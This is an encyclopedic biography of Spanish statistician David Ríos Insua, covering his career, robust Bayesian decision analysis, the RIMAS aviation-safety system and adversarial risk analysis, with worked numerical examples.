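# David Ríos Insua: his career, adversarial risk analysis and his views on AI

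## Education, posts and present role

David Ríos Insua (Madrid, 1964) is a Spanish mathematician and statistician. He studies decisions under uncertainty, especially when some of the uncertainty comes from an opponent who means to do harm. He is Research Professor of Risk Analysis and Data Science at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (ICMAT) in Madrid, a joint centre of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) and three Madrid universities, and a full member of Spain's Royal Academy of Sciences. He also heads ICMAT's DataLab group and, according to CSIC's recruitment notice *University Graduate*, its SECURIA project on secure artificial intelligence. The BBVA Foundation's *Announcement of the Spanish Society of Statistics, Operations Research and Data Science* (10 July 2026) lists him as one of four winners of a prize for an article on adversarial machine learning, the study of how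 deliberately altered data can mislead learning systems and how to protect them.

Several people in this field have names similar to David Ríos Insua's. His father, Sixto Ríos García, was a member of the same Academy. His brother, Sixto Ríos Insua, is a decision analyst who built up a research group at the Technical University of Madrid. Jesús Ríos is a co-author on adversarial risk analysis.

### Bayesian decision analysis

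Nearly all of Ríos Insua's work starts from Bayesian decision analysis, a procedure for choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. The decision maker gives each possible state of the world, θ, a probability p(θ) that expresses how strongly he or she believes in it. When data x arrive, Bayes' rule revises this probability to p(θ | x), which is proportional to p(x | θ) p(θ), the probability of seeing such data if θ were true multiplied by the old probability of θ. A utility u(a, θ) measures how much the decision maker values the outcome of action a when θ holds. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities weighted by the revised probabilities, Σ u(a, θ) p(θ | x). The best action is the one with the highest expected utility.

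He has applied the method to reservoir management, among other fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager must decide whether to release water before a possible storm. Releasing it loses 20 units of value whatever happens, while holding it loses nothing in dry weather and 100 units in a flood. If the manager puts the probability of a flood at 10 per cent, holding has an expected utility of −10 and releasing −20, so the manager holds. Then the forecast changes to heavy rain, and such a forecast is three times as likely before a flood as otherwise. This raises the odds of a flood from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25 per cent. Holding now has an expected utility of −25, so releasing is better.

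The probabilities here are the manager's, and another manager might start from different ones. In *Nuestra misión es proporcionar mejores métodos de decisión*, an interview with Sánchez Martín for the Madrid science portal madri+d, Ríos Insua said that probability is a property of the observer, not of the system being observed. He added that two people with different training will hold different beliefs, but their opinions converge as they come to share the same information, and a consensus can form. This convergence requires that neither person initially gave the truth a probability of zero and that both interpret the data in roughly the same way.

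### Studies in Madrid, Manchester and Leeds

Madrid already had an established school of statistics when Ríos Insua began to study, and his father, Sixto Ríos García, was one of its central figures. Gil Álvarez (2023), in *Las matemáticas del análisis de datos imprecisos*, her inaugural speech to the Academy, called Ríos García her scientific grandfather because he had taught her thesis supervisor. She wrote that he had been a pupil of the mathematician Julio Rey Pastor, who took the chair of analysis at Oviedo in 1911 and then worked with Felix Klein in Göttingen. By her account, Ríos García was researching multicriteria decisions by 1981. In these problems, a single choice has to serve several goals. His son's doctoral thesis dealt with the same class of problem.

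In *TIC3*, his speech on entering the Academy, Ríos Insua (2008) named three teachers: his father, his doctoral supervisor Simon French and his brother. He credited his father with his interest in research and in methods that help people decide. He thought this interest began about twenty-six years earlier, when he and his father discussed Newton's effect on physics and concluded that nobody had yet had a comparable effect on the social sciences.

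He graduated in mathematics from the Complutense University of Madrid in 1987, winning both the university's extraordinary prize and the national prize. He recalled that a third-year statistics course left him with deep doubts, and that a course in decision theory removed only some of them. French later won him over to the Bayesian approach. When Ríos Insua proposed to review non-Bayesian methods of decision support, French threatened to put him on the next plane back to Madrid. Ríos Insua gave way but continued the review in secret and, he told the Academy, found logical faults in every other method he looked at. An anecdote told at a ceremony is not evidence against those methods, but it does show when he committed to the Bayesian school, in which he said he had done essentially all his research over the following twenty years.

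Ríos Insua's doctorate spans two English universities because French changed jobs. According to Politecnico di Milano's *Simon French* (2009), French taught at Manchester from 1976 to 1988 and then became professor of operational research and information systems at Leeds. Operational research, also called operations research, uses mathematical models to plan and run complex organisations. ICMAT lists Ríos Insua's degree as a PhD in Computer Studies from Leeds, specialising in operational research.

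The year of the doctorate is less certain. Ríos Insua's thesis, *Sensitivity analysis in multi-objective decision making* (1989), examined how far a recommended choice depends on the judgements that go into it. The Complutense catalogue lists 1989 as the year he defended it, but the Real Academia de Ciencias' yearbook, *Anuario 2026* (2026), dates the doctorate to 1990. Both dates would be right if he defended the thesis late in 1989 and Leeds conferred the degree the next year. This is plausible, but neither source confirms it.

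### Vienna, Durham and the turn to real problems

When he returned to Spain, he joined his brother's group at the Technical University of Madrid. In 2008 he said he had learned there how to lead a research group by Adam Smith's "invisible hand", which he said works well when the people are good enough.

He held several posts abroad during or after this one. ICMAT lists him as a lecturer and researcher at Duke and Purdue in the United States, Paris-Dauphine, Aalto in Finland and the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology. He was also a researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, the Italian research council's institute for applied mathematics and information technology (CNR-IMATI) in Milan, and the Statistical and Applied Mathematical Sciences Institute in North Carolina, where he led two programmes.

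Ríos Insua told Sánchez Martín that his training had been theoretical and that, although he first met applications in England, his thesis remained "quite conceptual". He learned to start from a real problem at IIASA and Duke, and this changed what he worked on. If the problem is complex enough, existing methods will fail on it somewhere, which gives the researcher an interesting question of method and a chance to be useful.

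His later record fits that account. Besides reservoirs, he has worked on protecting critical infrastructure, on social robots and on public participation in politics. The Academy credits him with leading more than 60 national and international research projects and more than 20 industrial ones. He has also been scientific adviser to the company Aisoy Robotics. These numbers show that he had a steady supply of practical problems, but not whether the problems led to better methods.

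### Rey Juan Carlos University

His first full professorship on record was in statistics and operations research at Rey Juan Carlos University, a young institution with several campuses in the Madrid region. From 2002 to 2009 he was one of its vice-rectors, responsible for international relations and new technologies. He helped choose the university's management software, drew up its information technology strategy and planned its links with universities abroad. He told the Academy that, as a specialist in decisions, he had tried, "not always with success", to bring some rationality to the university's own decisions.

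The group he led there had two lines of research. One used stochastic models, which describe how chance affects a system over time, to estimate the reliability of combined hardware and software systems, and later of aerospace systems. The other was electronic democracy, applied mainly to participatory budgeting, in which citizens help decide how a public administration spends its money. The best-known scheme began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and about ten Spanish municipalities had tried something similar by the time of the madri+d interview. Ríos Insua found it curious that the organisers of such schemes used no formal decision or negotiation methods, even though few subjects are as likely to cause conflict as budgets. His department tested one of its own applications by using it to discuss the departmental budget.

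He was cautious about what technology could do for democracy. He thought electronic voting alone applied twenty-first-century technology to the political customs of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also rejected government by permanent online referendum. Voters have to deliberate before they vote, he argued, and only professional politicians have time to deliberate about everything. He added that people choose badly without deliberation and some support for the decision, as experimental economists and psychologists have shown. He told Sánchez Martín that these objections didn't rule out occasionally asking citizens about matters that directly affect them, such as a new school in the neighbourhood or the site of an incinerator.

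### The Royal Academy of Sciences

He also chose electronic democracy as the subject of his entry speech to the Royal Academy of Exact, Physical and Natural Sciences. Queen Isabel II founded the Academy by decree in 1847 with 36 seats, and it has since created more. Each full member holds a numbered medal, which passes to a successor when the seat becomes vacant. An elected member takes the seat only by reading a speech at a public ceremony, where an existing member replies.

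The Academy elected Ríos Insua on 26 January 2005, and he took his seat three years later, on 27 February 2008, the date from which his full membership counts. The delay was not unusual. José Bonet was elected five months after Ríos Insua and took his seat two months after him. Custom required new members to praise their predecessor, but Ríos Insua received a new medal, number 49, and had no predecessor, so he used the time to thank his three teachers. Javier Girón, one of the three academicians who had proposed him, gave the reply.

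The full title of the speech is *TIC3: Matemáticas, Política y Tecnologías de la Información y de las Comunicaciones* ("ICT3: Mathematics, Politics and Information and Communication Technologies"). In it he took his definitions of political terms from Wikipedia, as an example of collective intelligence, and illustrated them with passages from *Don Quixote*. He then discussed electronic government, the mathematics of voting and negotiation, and PARBUD, a computer system for preparing participatory budgets over the internet. He defined a conflict as a situation in which the actions of one individual or group affect those of another, and vice versa, and said it may call for strategic behaviour. In 2008 he emphasised settling conflicts without violence, through the analysis of negotiations. Adversarial risk analysis, his later and best-known contribution, deals with conflicts in which the other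 side does not want to settle.

Within the Academy he has been editor-in-chief of its mathematics journal, *RACSAM*, and its representative in a European project on emergency management. He has also contributed to its turn towards artificial intelligence. On 29 October 2025 the members agreed to fill a new seat in the mathematics section, medal 67, with a specialist in artificial intelligence, according to the call in Spain's official gazette, BOE's *Resolución de 29 de octubre de 2025* (2025). Ríos Insua, the statistician Daniel Peña and the mathematician Luis Vega proposed Gábor Lugosi of Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona, who works on the mathematics of machine learning, probability and combinatorial statistics. UPF announced his election on 5 March in *Gábor Lugosi appointed new permanent member of the Royal Academy of Sciences* (2026). Lugosi saw it as support for the mathematics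 of machine learning, which he considers fundamental to the responsible development of artificial intelligence.

Ríos Insua's part in this was as one of three proposers. The 2026 yearbook lists Peña, but not him, among the eight members of the Real Academia de Ciencias' commission on artificial intelligence. In *Asombrosa* (2025), a book on current science that the Academy produced with the technology company Kyndryl, Ríos Insua and Consuelo Martínez share the part on cybersecurity and cryptography, while other authors cover artificial intelligence.

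### The AXA-ICMAT Chair

By 2014 Ríos Insua had left Rey Juan Carlos for ICMAT, where he held the AXA-ICMAT Chair in Adversarial Risk Analysis. The chair received money from the AXA Research Fund, which the insurer AXA set up in 2007 to support work on socio-economic, environmental and health risks. ICMAT announced an endowment of 1.1 million euros and described the post as one of two "Permanent Chairs" the fund had awarded in Spain. CSIC's foundation was a partner.

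The chair was meant to study threats from people who watch, learn and adapt. ICMAT explained that most risk analysis had ignored intention, but that "terrorists are not like hurricanes", because an attacker has objectives and will change strategy to reach them. The announcement gave three examples of such problems: defending infrastructure against terrorism, bidding against rivals in an auction, and protecting a company's computers. The fund also wanted the chair to make ICMAT better at passing its results on to users outside universities.

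The AXA Research Fund's *AXA Chair in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, a summary written after the chair had closed, reports 93 papers in major journals, 10 books and 28 further projects, which brought in another 3.6 million euros, more than three times the original endowment. The chair supported 39 new researchers: 4 at bachelor's level, 6 at master's level, 14 doctoral students and 15 postdoctoral researchers. The practical results listed include a method for managing aviation safety risks, which the Spanish government tested in a system named RIMAS, and models that predict the risk of cardiovascular disease and colorectal cancer. The disease models involve no adversary, so the chair's work was broader than its name suggests. All these figures come from the funder, which has an interest in a good result, and the number of papers doesn't show how many the chair made possible.

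The fund dates the chair from September 2014 to August 2023 and refers to Ríos Insua as its holder in the past tense. His own group independently indicated that the chair was ending when it advertised courses, seminars and two workshops as "final year activities" of the chair in ICMAT's *bayesian year*. ICMAT's staff page and the Academy's 2026 yearbook still present him as the holder, but these entries are best read as out of date. Although the chair was called "permanent", its funding lasted nine years.

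### Position in 2026

Ríos Insua kept his post when the chair ended because he is a research professor on the staff of CSIC. In December 2024, ICMAT (2024) counted him as one of its three full academicians, and in July 2026 the BBVA Foundation described him as a Research Professor at ICMAT-CSIC.

He has two other affiliations. He is a professor of statistics and operations research at the Complutense University, where he took his first degree, but both ICMAT and the Academy list him as "on leave", which means that he keeps the rank while he works elsewhere. The Institute of Information Theory and Automation in Prague also has a staff page that lists him as "Researcher", with a local telephone number and his ICMAT email address. The page gives no dates or terms of employment. Because the Spanish evidence is so consistent, this is most likely a secondary or visiting affiliation, and nothing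 suggests that he has moved.

An ICMAT profile from about the time the chair began credits him with 14 monographs, more than 100 papers and refereed chapters, and 17 doctoral theses supervised. A little over a decade later, in 2026, the Academy listed 18 books and monographs, more than 160 refereed articles and chapters, and 27 theses.

He still takes doctoral students. One, Corrales Alonso, has worked under him at ICMAT since September 2024 on Bayesian methods for adversarial machine learning, and spent February to May 2026 at Duke with the statistician David Banks.

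## Decision analysis when the inputs are uncertain

The reservoir manager in the earlier example put the chance of a flood at exactly 10 per cent. Few people could justify choosing that figure over 8 or 13. If the decision has to serve several goals, the manager must also decide how much flood safety matters relative to water supply, usually by giving each goal a numerical weight. These weights are no easier to state exactly. In his thesis, Ríos Insua asked which actions are still worth considering when the decision maker can give only limits for such numbers.

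### Judgements with gaps

Standard Bayesian theory assumes that a person can say which of any two events is more likely, or that they are equally likely. It assumes the same about preferences. In *On the Foundations of Decision Making under Partial Information*, a working paper from a stay at IIASA, Ríos Insua (1990) dropped both assumptions but still required a person's comparisons to be consistent with one another.

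He proved that the beliefs of such a person correspond to a set P of probability distributions instead of a single one. The person judges event C at least as likely as event B exactly when p(B) ≤ p(C) for every p in P. If B is more likely under some distributions and C under others, the person has no settled judgement. A similar result gives a set U of utility functions. One action is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every combination of p in P and u in U. Bayes' rule still works, because it can be applied to each distribution separately when new data arrive.

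In the journal version, *On the foundations of decision making under partial information*, Ríos Insua (1992) described the result as "a family of coherent decision analyses". In effect, the analyst repeats the ordinary calculation for every admissible combination of inputs and keeps the conclusions that always hold.

### Which actions survive

One action dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for all admissible inputs and higher for some of them. The decision maker can discard any dominated action, which leaves the non-dominated ones. An action is potentially optimal if, for at least one admissible set of inputs, no alternative has a higher expected utility.

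A non-dominated action need not be potentially optimal. Suppose that the probability p of some state lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Action A yields 10 in that state and 0 otherwise, B always yields 4, and C yields 0 in that state and 10 otherwise.

| Action | Expected utility | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10p | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 10(1 − p) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

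A beats B only when p is above 0.4, and C beats B only when p is below 0.6. Neither beats B over the whole range, so B is non-dominated. But every p is above 0.4 or below 0.6, so A or C beats B at each p, and B is never optimal. A dominated action can also be potentially optimal. An action D that pays 13 in the state and loses 7 otherwise ties with A at p = 0.7 and does worse than A at every lower p. A therefore dominates D, but the tie makes D potentially optimal.

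Ríos Insua recommended looking for actions that pass both tests. He granted that, in principle, the decision maker need only discard the dominated ones. But the true inputs lie somewhere in the admissible set, and anyone who knew them would pick the action that is best under them, so the final choice should be potentially optimal. This argument is convincing if the decision maker can keep refining the inputs until one action is best, but it is weaker if they must choose today, because B guarantees an expected utility of 4 while A and C can each fall to 3.

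Ríos Insua illustrated this with a broker who must choose one of six investments, whose payoffs depend on how active the market is next year. The broker gives limits and comparisons instead of exact probabilities, for instance that a low or very low market is at least as likely as a medium or high one, and gives limits for the utilities too. This is enough to eliminate two investments. The other four pass both tests, so the broker has to think more carefully about the inputs that separate them.

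### Varying everything at once

Ríos Insua and French set out a general procedure in *A framework for sensitivity analysis in discrete multi-objective decision-making* (1991). Most earlier methods were rules of thumb for a particular decision aid and changed only one or two inputs at a time.

Varying one input at a time can make a decision look more secure than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 0.5 probability of success and is worth 10 if it succeeds, while a safe alternative is worth 4. The project's expected utility is 5. If only the probability drops, to 0.42, the expected utility is 4.2. If only the value of success drops, to 8.5, it is 4.25. The project is still better in both cases, but if both inputs drop together, its expected utility is 3.57, which is less than the safe alternative's 4.

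The 1991 framework lets all the inputs vary together and searches for actions that could be better than the current best. It also measures the distance the inputs must move before the recommendation changes. In the example of A and C, an estimate of p = 0.65 favours A, and it would have to fall by 0.15 before C was equally good. People revise their judgements as they see what follows from them, and this analysis helps them find which judgements need the most care.

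The drawback, as French acknowledged, was that the framework requires the analyst to solve very many optimisation problems. Proll, Salhi and Rios Insua warned in *Improving an optimization-based framework for sensitivity analysis in multi-criteria decision-making* (2001) that this might discourage its use in decision conferences, where a group meets to settle a question and needs results almost at once. They tried a way of solving fewer problems and an alternative based on distances.

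### Robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians were working on the same problem under the name robust Bayesian analysis. *An overview of robust Bayesian analysis* (Berger, Moreno and colleagues, 1994) defined the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The paper's contributors included Ríos Insua and Fabrizio Ruggeri, a statistician at CNR-IMATI in Milan who became one of his main collaborators.

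The most disputed input is the prior, the probability distribution that expresses beliefs before the data arrive. In an example from *Bayesian Robustness*, a set of lecture slides by Ruggeri (2018), an expert thinks that an unknown quantity is as likely to be above zero as below it, has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1, and is steadily less likely to take values further out. A normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution, which gives extreme values more probability, both fit this description, and the expert's beliefs give no reason to prefer either. If a measurement is 1, the normal prior leads to an estimate of 0.69 and the Cauchy prior to 0.52. If the measurement is 10, the estimates are 6.87 and 9.80.

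In a robust analysis, the analyst considers every prior that fits the expert's statements, a set usually written Γ, and reports the lowest and highest answers these priors produce. If the two are close, the choice of prior hardly matters. The range depends on which priors the analyst allows. In another of Ruggeri's examples, the probability that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 ranges from 0.208 to 0.600. Excluding priors with more than one peak narrows this to between 0.322 and 0.447.

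Ruggeri noted that most research had concentrated on the prior, partly because the calculations are easier. Ríos Insua came from decision analysis and also wanted to vary the decision maker's values. *Sensitivity analysis in statistical decision theory* (1997), which he wrote with Martín, French and others, allowed the prior and the utility function to change together. Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and Martín (2001) studied non-dominated alternatives under sets of loss functions, which measure how bad a wrong decision is.

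*Robust Bayesian Analysis*, edited by Ríos Insua and Ruggeri (2000), has 21 chapters. They wrote the first with James Berger, and Ríos Insua wrote another on foundations with Regino Criado. Later chapters deal with gas pipelines, medicine and software reliability. The editors presented robust analysis as an answer to the old complaint that Bayesian results depend on subjective inputs, but conceded that its impact was largely "yet to be seen in applied settings".

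### When the range leaves the choice open

A decision maker needs an action, and a range of answers is sometimes enough to choose one. Ruggeri described a city gas network whose cast-iron pipes fall into eight classes by diameter, depth and position. One question was which class to replace first. When the analysts summarised the experts' opinions with three quantiles, the estimated failure rate of narrow, shallow pipes under traffic ran from 0.147 to 0.305 per kilometre per year. This overlapped with the range for wide, shallow pipes under traffic, 0.116 to 0.167. With seven quantiles the ranges shrank to 0.187–0.249 and 0.127–0.147 and no longer overlapped, so the narrow pipes came first under every prior in the set.

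When the range is too wide, the analyst asks the experts for more detail or collects more data. The calculation can also show where more detail would help most. In a study of accidents at work, Ruggeri split the interval of the prior that contributed most to the uncertainty, which narrowed the range of expected accidents per worker from 0.05–0.58 to 0.15–0.24.

If there is nothing more to learn, the analyst can pick a convenient prior from the set, report the range beside the chosen answer, or apply a further rule. One rule, Γ-minimax, is to choose the action whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. Another is to minimise the greatest regret, which is the shortfall from the best action at a given prior. In the example with A, B and C, an analyst using either rule would choose B, even though it is the one action that is not optimal at any p. B's worst expected utility is 4 against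 3 for the others, and its greatest regret is 3 against 4. If the analyst could also toss a fair coin between A and C, both rules would lead to the toss instead of B, because its expected utility is 5 at every p.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that, with a set of priors, a worst-case plan made before the data arrive can differ from the worst-case choice made afterwards, whereas with a single prior the two agree. The complaint is therefore correct about some cases, since a set of priors may need an extra rule and the rule is itself a judgement. But a single prior avoids the problem only by settling in advance the open question of which prior to use. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) explains that some features of any single prior are arbitrary, because what people know does not determine it uniquely.

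The more serious weakness of Bayesian robustness is that it is little used. *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* describes it as a keyword of the 1980s and says the field then "somewhat dwindled". In 2018 Ruggeri still found very few applications. He blamed sets of priors that were based more on mathematics than on practice, and a lack of adequate software. He added that Bayesian statisticians now widely accept the need for sensitivity checks, but typically just compare a handful of priors or choose methods that are less sensitive to begin with.

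### Electronic democracy

When several people disagree, the analyst also has a set of inputs, much as with one unsure person. In participatory budgeting, citizens can immediately discard any budget that everyone likes less than some alternative, but they still have to negotiate or vote on the rest. According to Sánchez Martín, Ríos Insua's group at Rey Juan Carlos coordinated a research network on electronic democracy, E-democracia CM, which included three other Madrid universities, Manchester Business School, CNR-IMATI and Lomonosov University in Moscow. It also led a European Science Foundation programme with laboratories in nearly ten countries. The Spanish trials of participatory budgeting were modest. Ríos Insua singled out Petrer, a town near Alicante, while some other councils had only let residents choose a few cheap public works in their districts. He thought the technology for electronic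 voting was mature, but that Spain lacked the political will to change its electoral law.

### RIMAS and aviation safety

The Royal Academy of Sciences and Spain's aviation safety agency, AESA, jointly developed RIMAS (Risk Management in Aviation Safety), a decision support system. International rules require each country to have a programme that identifies the main dangers in civil aviation and acts on them. In *Luces y sombras del Big Data y la inteligencia artificial*, a speech to the Academy, Ríos Insua (2021) said that before the pandemic Spain had more than 2.5 million aircraft movements and about 30,000 safety occurrences a year, some 40 of them in the most serious category.

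Agencies had usually set their priorities with risk matrices, tables that place each hazard in a cell according to how likely and how severe it is. Ríos Insua said that these matrices have several well-known flaws and that people use them too often, including in cybersecurity and national security. One flaw is that a single cell can hold very different hazards. For example, a hypothetical cell for events that happen one to ten times a year and cost 1 to 10 million euros each could hold one hazard that costs 1 million euros a year and another that costs 100 million. Risk matrices also don't estimate how much harm an extra hour of inspection would prevent.

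RIMAS replaces the cells with forecasts. It covers 88 types of event, such as engine failures and runway excursions, and divides aircraft into four weight categories. Severity has five levels, from no effect on safety to an accident that destroys an aircraft or kills someone. For each type of event, RIMAS predicts the frequency and the consequences, including deaths, injuries, delays, repairs and damage to the country's image. This took nearly 2,000 forecasting models, so the team had to automate choosing and fitting them. The system then looks for the allocation of resources, mainly inspectors' time, that gives the highest expected utility.

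The project had a budget of 300,000 euros over two years. Elvira, Bernal and colleagues (2020), in *Safer skies over Spain*, reported AESA's estimate that it saved about 800 million euros a year in "equivalent safety costs". Ríos Insua compared this with CSIC's entire budget for 2021, 906 million euros. The estimate compares the actual safety results under RIMAS's recommendations with those the old policies would have produced. Nobody could observe the latter, so the saving depends on assumptions about them. It also includes costs such as delays and repairs, and is not money AESA could spend.

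A second published estimate of the saving is much lower. *2019 Edelman Finalist Spanish Aviation Safety & Security Agency (AESA)* (2019), from INFORMS, the American operations research society, puts it at 25 per cent of annual equivalent safety costs, or nearly 230 million dollars. Kilgore (2019), in *2019 Edelman Finalist*, gives the same amount when introducing a podcast with Ríos Insua and two AESA officials. At the exchange rate of the time, this was about 205 million euros. That implies total costs of roughly 820 million euros before the saving, which is close to the 800 million that AESA reported as the saving. Someone may have confused the total cost with the saving, or the later estimate may have counted more kinds of cost. The lower figure is safer to quote, and it would still be several hundred times the project's budget.

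INFORMS named AESA one of six finalists for its 2019 Franz Edelman Award, a prize for applied operations research. The award went to the Louisville Metropolitan Sewer District and the company Tetra Tech, as INFORMS announced in *Improving water quality with operations research* (2019).

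## Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for advising one party whose risks depend partly on an opponent's choices. The analyst treats the opponent's choice as uncertain and derives the probability of each option from a model of how the opponent decides. For example, a burglar who sees an alarm may choose another house, so the probability of a burglary depends on what the householder does and on what the burglar wants.

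### How the method arose

Ríos Insua led two programmes at the Statistical and Applied Mathematical Sciences Institute (SAMSI), which ran a programme on risk analysis, extreme events and decision theory in 2007–08. A NISS/SAMSI newsletter (2008) announced a workshop for this programme on 21 May 2008. The next day, Ríos Insua co-chaired a conference session at which Jesús Ríos, then at SAMSI and Aalborg University, spoke on risk analysis for auctions, according to the Interface Foundation of North America's *INTERFACE 2008 Program* (2008).

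*One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding* (Ríos, Ríos Insua and Banks, 2008) worked through an auction and acknowledged SAMSI's support. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks, 2009), published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, set out the general framework for adversarial risk analysis. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Ríos and Ríos Insua, 2012) applied it to terrorism and credited SAMSI and the US National Science Foundation with the initial support. The three men then wrote a book, *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Rios and Insua, 2015), which won the 2017 DeGroot Prize of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis.

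David Banks of Duke University brought experience of American counterterrorism. He had worked at the Departments of Transportation and of Health and Human Services, and sat on a National Academies panel that reviewed how the Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism. In a 2008 talk, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, Banks complained that the department's computer model drew the probability of each option in a terrorist's decision at random and independently, so the probabilities for a single decision did not add up to one. The panel also found the model's treatment of these decisions needlessly complex.

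Banks also described an exercise from 2002–03, when the US government feared a smallpox attack. It compared four defences, from stockpiling vaccine to inoculating nearly everyone, in 100 simulations of the costs. The minimax rule, which guards against the worst case, favoured mass inoculation in 39 simulations and stockpiling in 13. Minimising the expected loss favoured stockpiling in 99, but in only 15 after the analysts raised the probability of an attack from 5 to 30 per cent for a country that had only stockpiled vaccine, and by less for the other defences. The best choice therefore depended on the attack probabilities, which no intelligence analyst had supplied.

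Jesús Ríos worked on tools for obtaining such numbers. In his *ERCIM "Alain Bensoussan" Fellowship Scientific Report*, he listed diagrams for decisions involving several parties, procedures for drawing out a client's beliefs about an adversary's thinking, and algorithms for solving the resulting models. He later moved to IBM's research centre in New York State. The basic plan of helping one party maximise expected utility came from decision analysis, Ríos Insua's field.

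### When the attacker sees the defence

In the simplest case, a defender chooses a defence d, an attacker sees it and chooses an attack a, and an uncertain outcome s follows. The analyst works for the defender and proceeds in four steps.

1. **Write down the defender's expected utility.** Her utility is u_D(d, a, s), and she gives each outcome the probability p_D(s | d, a). Averaging over outcomes gives ψ_D(d, a), the value to her of each pair of choices. Her expected utility for a defence is then Σ ψ_D(d, a) p_D(a | d), summed over the attacks. She lacks only p_D(a | d), the probability of each attack given her defence.
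2. **Write down the attacker's problem.** He wants the attack with the highest expected utility by his own values and probabilities. She does not know these, so she describes them with random quantities U_A and P_A, whose distribution expresses her beliefs about him.
3. **Simulate his reply.** A computer draws a utility and a set of probabilities from that distribution, finds the attacker's best reply to d, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which a is the best reply estimates p_D(a | d).
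4. **Choose the defence.** The analyst puts these probabilities into the defender's expected utility and picks the d for which it is highest.

The third step differs from an earlier proposal by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema, who made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for the attacker. Ríos and Ríos Insua objected that an attacker who maximises expected utility would always take the best option. In ARA, the attack probabilities come entirely from the defender's ignorance of which option the attacker considers best.

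In an invented example, protecting a site costs the defender 10, and a successful attack costs the defender 100. Both sides agree that an attack succeeds with probability 0.2 if the site is protected and 0.8 if it is not. Attacking costs the attacker 45. The defender doesn't know what the attacker would gain from success, but thinks every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely.

An analyst who uses only the average gain of 50 calculates that attacking the unprotected site is worth 0.8 × 50 − 45 = −5 to the attacker. The analyst concludes that the attacker will not attack and that protection would waste 10.

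With ARA, the analyst keeps the whole range of gains. The attacker strikes the unprotected site if 0.8 times his gain exceeds 45, so his gain must be above 56.25. The defender gives this a probability of 0.4375. If she protects the site, he would strike only for a gain above 225, which she has ruled out.

| Method | Probability of attack without protection | Expected loss without protection | Expected loss with protection | Advice |
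|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain only | 0 | 0 | 10 | Do not protect |
| ARA | 0.4375 | 0.4375 × 0.8 × 100 = 35 | 10 | Protect |

Using the average gain is misleading because the attacker acts on his actual gain, and many of the possible gains are large enough to make him attack. The advice also holds if the estimated probability of attack is somewhat wrong, because protection is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack on the unprotected site is above 0.125. If the gain is uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum, the probability is above 0.125 for any maximum above about 64.

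### The same case as a Bayesian game

Game theory can give the same answer. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players don't know each other's utilities. Each player has a type, which fixes the player's utilities and probabilities, and the types have a prior distribution. In the example, each possible gain is a type of attacker. Only types with a gain above 56.25 attack an unprotected site. The defender averages over the types, gets 0.4375 again, and protects.

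In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) proved that the two approaches agree whenever the attacker sees the defence and the defender has the same beliefs about him in both. This is because the attacker can respond to what he sees without a theory of how the defender thinks. ARA's contribution to such problems is a practical procedure for specifying the attacker's types and their probabilities.

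The two can differ when both sides move at once, because the attacker must then guess what the defender will do. Suppose the numbers are the same, but the attacker cannot see whether the site is protected and gives protection a probability of q. He then expects an attack to succeed with probability 0.8 − 0.6q, and attacks if his gain multiplied by that probability exceeds 45. If the defender thinks an attack has probability r, she expects to lose 10 + 20r with protection and 80r without it, so she should protect the site if r is above one sixth.

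In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each side's plan is the best reply to the other's, and q must equal the defender's actual probability of protecting. If she always protected, the attacker would never attack, and she could save the 10. If she never protected, he would attack with probability 0.4375, and she would do better to protect. In the only equilibrium, she protects with probability 0.43, which makes the probability of an attack exactly one sixth.

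The equilibrium requires each side to predict the other correctly. ARA doesn't require q to be correct and instead uses the defender's judgement of what the attacker probably expects. If she is sure that he expects no protection, the probability of an attack is 0.4375 and she should protect. If she treats every q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability is about 0.152, just under one sixth, so she should leave the site unprotected. Her expected loss is then 12.1, compared with 13.0 if she protects it.

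### The dispute over common knowledge

The argument for replacing equilibrium analysis with ARA runs as follows.

1. To compute an equilibrium, an analyst needs the utilities and probabilities of both sides. The theory assumes that each side knows the other's, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. This is the common knowledge assumption.
2. Terrorists, hackers and business rivals hide what they want and what they believe, so the assumption fails in many of the conflicts where defenders want advice.
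3. The recommended defence is often sensitive to the values the analyst assumes for the attacker, so a wrong guess can do damage.
4. An analyst who works for the defender can interview only her, and needs only her beliefs about the attacker to find the action with the highest expected utility.

The analyst should therefore stop looking for an equilibrium and treat the attacker's action as one more uncertain quantity.

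Game theorists can use Harsanyi's types to model players who don't know each other's utilities. Ríos and Ríos Insua objected that the players must still share a prior over the types, and would have to disclose their true beliefs about each other to compute the equilibrium. Ríos and Ríos Insua considered this as unrealistic as assuming that players know each other's utilities, especially in counterterrorism.

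The claim that one player's beliefs are enough is older than ARA. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player should assign probabilities to the other players' actions as to anything else uncertain. They thought the search for "solution concepts" had blurred the difference between how people should play and how they do play. According to Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, they wanted players to use all the evidence they had about how others behave, and pointed out that rational players who did so need not end up in a Nash equilibrium.

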